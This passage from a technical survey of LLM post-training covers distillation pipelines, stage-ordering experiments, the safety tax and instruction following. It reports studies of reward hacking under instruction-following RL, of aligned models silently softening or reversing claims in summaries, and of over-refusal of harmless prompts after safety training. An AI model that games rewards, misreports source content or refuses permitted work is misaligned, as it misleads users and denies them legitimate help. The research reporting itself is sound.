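The teachers also had to resemble the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with the much stronger Qwen3-235B-A22B, the student's AIME 2026 score fell to 51.6%, below its starting point. The KL divergence per token between student and teacher started at about 0.19, compared with 0.04 for the original specialist. With the original specialist, a variant that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens worked almost as well as the simple method, but with the outside teacher, the student solved fewer than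 1% of the problems.

A developer may therefore be unable to add good behavior just by using another company's assistant as the teacher. An outside teacher can work, as when Qwen's small models learned from larger ones, but SFT on the teachers' responses had first brought the small models closer to their teachers.

### General RL and rare faults in GLM-4.5

Zhipu AI's GLM models reached distillation by a different route. The 355-billion-parameter model in *GLM-4.5* (2025) finished with general RL, which had four parts:

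- **Holistic RL** used about 5,000 prompts from 139 narrow categories. A reward model learned from people's preferences, which took instruction following, safety and factual accuracy into account. Language models also scored responses with rubrics.
- **Instruction-following RL** covered 151 types of constraint. Rules, a trained reward model and a model that wrote critiques supplied the rewards.
- **Function-calling RL** rewarded correct tool calls. For tasks over many turns, Zhipu trained specialists and distilled them into the main model, an early use of the pattern Xiaomi later applied to everything.
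- **Pathology RL** targeted mixed languages, excessive repetition and formatting mistakes.

In Zhipu's published training curve for instruction following, the score on a separate benchmark rose along with the reward over about 1,000 steps, and the team saw no clear evidence of reward hacking. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward had developed problems within about 700 steps. However, Zhipu's run included no other general tasks, and the curve doesn't show whether conversational quality fell, as it had when NVIDIA rewarded only compliance with instructions.

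Pathology RL targets faults that often appear in fewer than 1% of responses, so most batches in ordinary RL contain little evidence about them. Suppose a model mixes languages in 0.5% of responses and writes a group of 16 responses to each prompt. Only about 8% of groups will contain the fault, and a penalty for it will have no effect in the rest. Zhipu therefore collected prompts that were especially likely to trigger the faults. If a prompt triggers a fault in 20% of responses, about 97% of groups will contain it.

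DeepSeek had instead rewarded R1 on every response for staying in one language. Zhipu's approach should use less training to correct a rare fault, but it can miss faults that the selected prompts don't trigger. Zhipu says this lowered the remaining error rates but gives no figures in its description of the stage.

### GLM-5 learns from its earlier checkpoints

For the 744-billion-parameter model in *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu ran reasoning RL, agent RL and general RL in turn, then added distillation at the end.

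General RL now had three goals. The most basic was correctness, which meant avoiding factual errors, ignored instructions, faulty logic and clumsy language. The second was emotional intelligence, meaning empathetic and natural responses. The third was quality in particular tasks, such as translation or role-play. Safety was not a named goal.

The rewards again came from several sources. Zhipu combined rules with two kinds of reward model, since generative ones are harder to exploit than those that output a score directly, but their scores vary more. It also used responses written by skilled people as examples of style, because it found that models trained only on other models' text become wordy and formulaic.

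To recover skills the model had lost during training, Zhipu used the last checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers in GLM-5's final stage. The student answered prompts from each teacher's training set and received the same kind of per-token advantage as MiMo-V2-Flash. One response per prompt was enough because the teacher's probabilities removed the need to compare responses within a group.

If the student started from the general-RL checkpoint and that checkpoint was also a teacher, the two initially agreed on conversational prompts. The reasoning teacher would correct the student wherever its mathematics had deteriorated. Distillation would then mostly repair the damage alignment had done to reasoning while preserving the alignment. This reverses the usual argument for putting alignment last. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such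 a teacher as "a memory of a previous training stage".

GLM-5 ranked first among open models for both text and code on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), roughly level with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, eight more than its predecessor, GLM-4.7. These results show that a model whose training ends with distillation can still please users, but they don't measure how much distillation contributed. The recovery in Nemotron-Cascade 2 is better evidence that earlier checkpoints can restore lost skills.

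### DeepSeek drops its mixed RL run

DeepSeek adopted the same pattern for V4 in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps most of V3.2's post-training but replaces the mixed RL stage entirely with on-policy distillation, in which more than ten specialist models score the text the student generates. For V3.2, DeepSeek had trained the student on text the specialists wrote, then used RL to close the remaining gap.

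DeepSeek now also trains separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, using different length penalties, so that the final model can offer three modes.

For tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek now has the model in training judge responses using rubrics, much as Kimi K2 did, instead of reward models that output a single number. RL improves the model's judging along with its writing. DeepSeek says this approach makes the scores robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations.

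DeepSeek calculates the KL divergence over the full vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. It found that using only the token the student generated gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. Ma and colleagues had found the single-token version stable enough with three closely related teachers, so using the full vocabulary may matter more with ten or more teachers. Storing every probability would take too much memory, so DeepSeek stores the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recomputes the probabilities when needed.

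DeepSeek says distillation largely avoids the losses that come with mixed RL or merging weights. This is a change of view, since it had presented V3.2's mixed RL as the way to prevent forgetting. The comparison by Ma and colleagues gives the new view only modest support. Distillation also isn't always the final step. According to Interconnects, Microsoft combined three specialists into MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) through SFT on their responses, then ran another round of RL.

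### Alignment moves into the teachers

All of these pipelines keep alignment training. Xiaomi trains a safety specialist, NVIDIA trains a chat specialist, Zhipu completes general RL before it distills, and DeepSeek uses rubric rewards to train its specialists. Developers still have to choose the prompts, write the rubrics and prevent reward hacking, and distillation determines how much of this training carries over to the released model.

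Distillation can also pass on traits the developer didn't choose. *Imprinting* (2026) made some teachers more inclined to avoid harm and others more accepting of it, then used them to teach students ordinary tasks. The students picked up the teacher's attitude toward harm as well as its skill. This also happened under on-policy distillation, where the students never saw text written by the teacher. The effect was weaker with teachers from the Mistral family. A mathematics or coding specialist whose RL has weakened its refusals might therefore weaken the student's too, even if the safety specialist is excellent.

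Distillation may make a student model less safe even when the teacher is not harmful. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made student models from several families more likely to comply with harmful requests. The experiments trained only a small set of added weights, so the effect may be larger or smaller when all the weights are trained.

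Other results are more encouraging. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a small model that had learned safety during pretraining to teach another of the same size. On-policy distillation brought the student closest to the teacher's resistance to attacks, while training on the teacher's own responses sometimes worked worse than ordinary safety training. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of AlpacaEval's 805 harmless instructions, but the student learned the teacher's safety behavior without becoming overcautious. SafeSteer distills only part of the teacher's behavior, so a student trained on every token might be more likely to become overcautious.

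The balance between teachers also matters. *Open-MOPD* (2026) found that domains transferred unevenly even when every prompt went to the right teacher. As with R1's SFT data, domains with short responses have less influence when every token counts equally. If safety responses average 500 tokens and mathematics responses 10,000, safety gets less than 5% of the training signal from an equal number of prompts. Xiaomi and Zhipu average the loss within each response, which should prevent this particular imbalance.

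A student that matches its teacher on familiar prompts may also have become worse on others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained Qwen3-8B students on three mathematics datasets. The students reached 97% of their specialist teachers' scores on benchmarks close to the training data. On harder competition problems, they fell 8.6 points below the model they had started from, although their teachers had fallen further, by 11.4 points. The students still ended up three points below where they began when the teacher was Qwen3-32B, which was better than the student on the hard problems too. Combining broader training data with a stronger teacher removed the loss.

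The experiments didn't test safety, but what a student learns from a safety teacher might be just as narrow. The student could match its teacher on direct requests like those in training and still fail on an unfamiliar jailbreak.

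## Independent experiments on what these stages change

A developer's table of scores by stage covers only one training sequence, so it can't show how a different order of stages or different data would have changed the results. Academic groups have tested such changes by training many models that differ in one respect. Most of these models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and their training is far shorter than a company's.

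### Whether the last stage wins

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the order of SFT, DPO and GRPO. They built 11 training sets from American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. The first group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% across the sets. They trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with SFT alone, or with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both in either order. GRPO rewarded particular survey answers, not correct reasoning.

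Their agreement score is *n*₁/(*n*₁ + *n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ count the model's answers that match each group's majority. A score of 0.5 means the model favors neither group. If 70% of the training answers come from one group and the model then scores 0.9 for that group, training has amplified the imbalance. All five training paths amplified it on questions the training covered. SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO amplified it least, while putting DPO last amplified it more. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes the model so confident that its sampled answers rarely differ, which leaves little training signal for GRPO.

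Whether the last stage overrode earlier training depended on the method. Liu and colleagues started with 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data made all 11 neutral. DPO on balanced data changed each model's leaning only slightly, and the most partisan models needed data with a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. When the training sequence included GRPO, some models could not be made neutral with any mixture of data.

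A reversal could also be easy to undo. Some models first learned to give Republican answers, then leaned Democratic after two more stages. Further fine-tuning on Republican answers flipped 83% of their Democratic answers, compared with 28% for models that had leaned Democratic from the start.

SFT therefore overwrote earlier training much more readily than DPO or GRPO did. This is consistent with Qwen3's results, where mathematics performance fell more during the late SFT stage than during general RL. But a multiple-choice survey is a narrow test, while a company's final SFT stage covers many kinds of task at once.

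Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, tested an order closer to those in the pipelines. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL on mathematics and RL on checkable instructions, in both orders. They sampled 32 answers per prompt and recorded whether any succeeded, because GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when every answer fails.

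Mathematics RL raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average success on IFEval by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. The model became more consistent in both its successes and its failures. The average score alone does not show this loss, which matters to a developer who plans to train instruction following next.

Running mathematics RL and instruction-following RL one after the other did not preserve both skills in either order. Instruction-following RL taught the model to answer immediately instead of working towards an answer. When mathematics RL followed, the share of mathematics prompts with both right and wrong attempts fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps, so the model could learn from almost none of them. In the other order, instruction-following RL undid much of the gain in mathematics. A penalty for drifting from the earlier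 model could preserve mathematics performance, but the setting that did so gave the smallest gain in instruction following.

Nemotron-Cascade ran mathematics RL after instruction-following RL and still improved in mathematics. Its models first learned long reasoning from a large SFT dataset, so they were probably less likely to answer immediately than Wei and colleagues' base models. Wei and colleagues also ran each setting only once. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, training instruction following first has a practical benefit, since the resulting checkpoint can serve as a teacher during later distillation.

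### Summaries that quietly change the source

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, studied a fault that the developers' stage tables don't measure. When an aligned model summarizes a document that makes a false or offensive claim, it may soften or even reverse the claim without telling the reader. For example, if a document concludes that antibiotics cure colds, the model might write in its summary that they don't.

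The test has 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair follow the same template, but one makes a claim the model agrees with and the other makes a conflicting claim. A summary is faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, even if it adds a clearly separate disclaimer. The FaithGap is the percentage of faithful summaries for documents the model agrees with minus the percentage for documents it disagrees with. A model that faithfully summarizes 99% of the first kind and 75% of the second has a FaithGap of 24 points. A model that summarizes both kinds equally badly has no gap, so the measure isolates the effect of disagreement.

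The table gives the gap in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | SFT's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, released | 6.3 | 26.1 | 24% |
| Tülu 3 70B, released | 4.2 | 31.2 | 13% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released | 5.0 | 11.3 | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by the researchers | 9.7 | 21.8 | 44% |
| The same, without safety data | 8.7 | 20.2 | 43% |

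Zahraei and colleagues conclude that SFT produces about 40–45% of the final gap. That estimate comes from their own training runs, and SFT's share was much smaller in the released Tülu 3 models. DPO added more to the gap than SFT in every case. RL on checkable tasks then changed it little, leaving it at 23.2 points for the smaller Tülu 3 model and 31.4 for the larger.

DPO also made the fault harder to notice. When Tülu 3 70B summarized safety-related documents it disagreed with, the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. The share that reversed the claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while the share of hedged summaries rose only slightly.

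Zahraei and colleagues looked for a cause by scoring faithful and unfaithful summaries with Tülu 3's reward model. It scored the faithful summary higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics but in only 78.6% on safety topics. The reward model therefore generally favors faithful summaries, but it does so least on safety topics, where the models are least faithful. This is only indirect evidence about DPO, which doesn't use a reward model, and another way of pairing the summaries gave a conflicting result.

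In a second, more direct test of the preference data, Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the DPO pairs so that the chosen responses were faithful summaries of disagreeable documents, then reran only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Much of the problem therefore comes from which responses the data favor, and RLHF might cause the same problem if it used similar preferences. A fair comparison of DPO and RLHF would require training both on the same data.

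Safety examples explain only part of the gap. Removing them from SFT and DPO improved faithfulness on safety topics by 7.5 points but slightly worsened it on factual and mathematical topics, so the overall gap barely changed.

The test documents present their claims as conclusions of large studies, which may make the fault look worse than it usually is. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models gave unfaithful summaries 37–46% of the time, but mostly by hedging. Only two of 4,592 responses reversed the claim without saying so. The stage comparisons also used ordinary assistants, not models trained for long reasoning. Writing out reasoning first did not help the most affected models, and Llama 3.1 70B's gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

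### What safety training costs in reasoning

The experiment in *Safety Tax* started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made by fine-tuning a Qwen assistant on chains of thought. The researchers trained it on 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal, in which each example has a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, or SafeChain, which contains long reasoning about safety.

| Checkpoint | Average reasoning score | Harmful responses |
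|---|---|---|
| Qwen assistant | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning SFT | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Reasoning SFT more than tripled the rate of harmful responses, so here a later safety stage had damage to repair. This experiment can't show whether RL causes similar damage, because the model had no RL. DirectRefusal made the model safer than the original assistant but also worse at reasoning. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by only seven points but didn't restore safety to its original level.

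Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety examples harm reasoning because another model wrote them. They had s1.1-7B rewrite the examples in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten examples. Training on the original DirectRefusal data lowered the model's average reasoning score from 57.8 to 18.5, while training on the rewritten data lowered it to 48.7. The average safety score was 99.5 with the original data and 96.3 with the rewritten data.

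Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1, a dataset that already contained careful reasoning about safety policies, where it raised the reasoning score from 40.7 to 44.1. Unfamiliar wording therefore can't explain the whole loss. Xie and colleagues also found that 10 examples were enough to produce effective refusals. The standard five passes through 1,000 examples may be far more training than a model needs, and this excess may cause some of the safety tax.

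Using RL for safety training is another way to reduce the loss in reasoning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that RL improved both safety and reasoning across several model families, while SFT worsened reasoning and gave unstable safety gains.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods in *SAVeR²*. They fine-tuned reasoning models on only 100 safety prompts, then ran GRPO on safety and reasoning problems together. A language model graded the safety responses on whether the reasoning assessed the request's safety and agreed with the answer, whether anything in the response was harmful, and whether the answer was useful.

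At each step, they calculated the gradient *g*ₛ for safety and *g*ᵣ for reasoning. The gradient determines how training changes the model's weights. If the two conflicted, they replaced the safety gradient with

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

Suppose a model has two weights, with a reasoning gradient of (1, 0) and a safety gradient of (−3, 4). The −3 works against reasoning, so the formula removes it, giving (0, 4). If the gradients don't conflict, the formula leaves the safety gradient unchanged. This protects reasoning only approximately, because the formula treats each update as very small.

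The table shows Sun and colleagues' results for three models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The reasoning average covers mathematics, code and general knowledge.

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7B | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14B | 65.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8 to 33.7, a loss not visible in the averages. The gradient correction accounts for only part of the good result, since the 7B model still scored 90.6 on MATH-500 without it, compared with 93.1 with it. Even the STAR-1 version of this model averaged 61.5 on reasoning, only four points below the original, whereas Xie and colleagues' model lost 17 points with STAR-1 data. The size of the tax evidently depends heavily on the model, the training settings and the tests.

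Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter R1 for 500 steps, so their method has at least run at a developer's scale. R1's score on a test of whether its reasoning identifies the risks in a request rose from 38.0 to 73.0, while its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 86.6 to 85.3. The main comparison for R1 includes no mathematics or coding scores, so it doesn't show how well the method preserves reasoning in a model of that size.

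Safety training still increased the share of harmless prompts that the 7B model refused, from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones to the training reduced this to 22.3%, while the average score on two safety tests fell from 99.0 to 96.1.

### Blocking harm in many languages

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, used templates to test the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones in up to 60 languages. They replaced the harmful words in an English prompt with a labeled gap, such as one for an illegal drug, and translated the rest. Filling the gap with a harmful or a harmless term gives two requests with nearly the same wording. A model that refuses both may be reacting to the phrasing more than the content.

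English results poorly predicted results in the other languages. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct complied with none of the English HarmBench prompts but with 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%).

Neuwinger and colleagues then fine-tuned released assistants on refusals, harmless answers and general instructions, and applied DPO using pairs sampled from the fine-tuned model. The first two score columns come from the multilingual version of HarmBench. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems.

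| Model | Training | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | As released | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3 |
| | Safety SFT | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3 |
| | Then DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | As released | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0 |
| | Safety SFT | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6 |
| | Then DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | As released | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0 |
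| | Safety SFT | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9 |
| | Then DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5 |

SFT made all three models safer but more likely to refuse harmless requests, and DPO then reduced those refusals. In Apertus 1.5's own pipeline, DPO had sharply increased refusals, so the effect depends on the preference data, not just the algorithm. The reduction was partly specific to these prompts, since DPO raised Olmo's refusal rate on OR-Bench from 26.4% to 49.8%.

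Some of those refusals were probably justified. Safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with only 65% of the labels marking prompts as harmless, and a judge model classified about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful.

All three models got worse at mathematics during SFT and recovered little with DPO. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that their general instruction data were poor, in which case a company with better data might lose less. The safety gains seem more likely to carry over, since they also appeared in languages absent from the training data.

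### Instruction following in trained and released models

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) compares SFT, RL and the two combined. Its benchmark, MathIF, consists of 420 mathematics problems with added instructions, such as to answer without commas or in fewer than 500 words. The researchers trained four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics alone. The table shows the percentage of responses that followed every instruction.

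| Training | 1.5B | 7B | Math 1.5B | Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 16.0 | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| SFT | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 7.9 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| RL alone | 9.5 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 7.9 |

Only the ordinary 7B model shows a clear loss, since the other models scored poorly from the start and the sampling error is more than a point. SFT halved the 7B model's score, and RL afterwards barely changed it. RL alone lowered the score less. As in Llama-Nemotron, most of the damage came from reasoning-focused SFT rather than RL.

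The ranking was different among the 23 released models that Fu and colleagues tested. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained with RL directly from a base model, followed every instruction in only 15.5% of responses. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B model, which had only SFT, reached 42.6%, and Qwen3-32B reached 43.8%. But DeepSeek's SFT data also included general assistant examples, and Open-Reasoner-Zero had no comparable training, so the released models can't show whether SFT or RL is better for instruction following.

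Longer reasoning seems to weaken a model's attention to its instructions. When Fu and colleagues repeated the instruction at the end of Qwen3-32B's chain of thought, full compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could evidently follow many of the instructions it had previously failed to follow, so part of the problem was attention rather than lost ability.

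Training directly on instruction following can also make answers worse. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) used RL that rewarded only compliance with instructions a program could check. Across five settings with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, average compliance on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while answer quality, rated from 1 to 10 by a language model, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. Released models can show the same fault. When a prompt required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" instead of the explanation it gave without that requirement.

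Three pairs of released OLMo 3 checkpoints give evidence closer to real pipelines. In each pair, the RL checkpoint followed more instructions but wrote worse answers than the DPO checkpoint. The RL stage also included other tasks, so the instruction reward may not be the only cause.

Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem without a reward model. They measured how probable each answer was given only the user's request, without the added instructions. An answer received a bonus if this probability fell between those of two answers the model had written before RL, one with the instructions and one without. Answers more probable than both received no reward at all, because otherwise the model learned to write repetitive, predictable text. Compliance rose to 34.6%, a smaller gain, but quality stayed at 4.6. Nemotron-Cascade's combined reward addressed the same conflict using a large preference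 model.

### Disagreement over hallucination

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 released reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on two tests of factual questions. The table gives the range of accuracy changes in percentage points.

| Reasoning training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RL | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
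| RL alone | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| SFT alone | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence generally reduces hallucination, while SFT or RL alone increases it. They found that models trained with only one stage more often repeated the same faulty reasoning. RL-only models also tended to give answers that didn't match their reasoning.

The comparisons aren't well matched, though. Yao and colleagues compared R1 with the finished DeepSeek-V3 assistant, and Qwen3-32B with its own non-thinking mode. The second comparison measures the benefit of thinking before answering, not the effect of any training stage. They also classed Qwen3-14B as SFT-only, although Qwen had also trained it with on-policy distillation. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out that data, rewards and optimization all changed together in these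 pairs. It recommends training one base checkpoint with different rewards, keeping everything else fixed, and using several random seeds.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found much higher hallucination rates after large-scale RL or training on long chains of thought. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, treats the effect of the full sequence as unresolved. The findings may disagree partly because the tests measure different things. Yao and colleagues measured correct answers, so a model got no credit for saying it didn't know. The survey cites evidence that RL makes models less likely to abstain, which could increase both correct and invented answers.

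That tendency probably depends on the reward. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, guessing can only raise the reward. Nemotron 3 Ultra came to abstain much more often during its multi-environment RL, so RL doesn't always push a model toward guessing.
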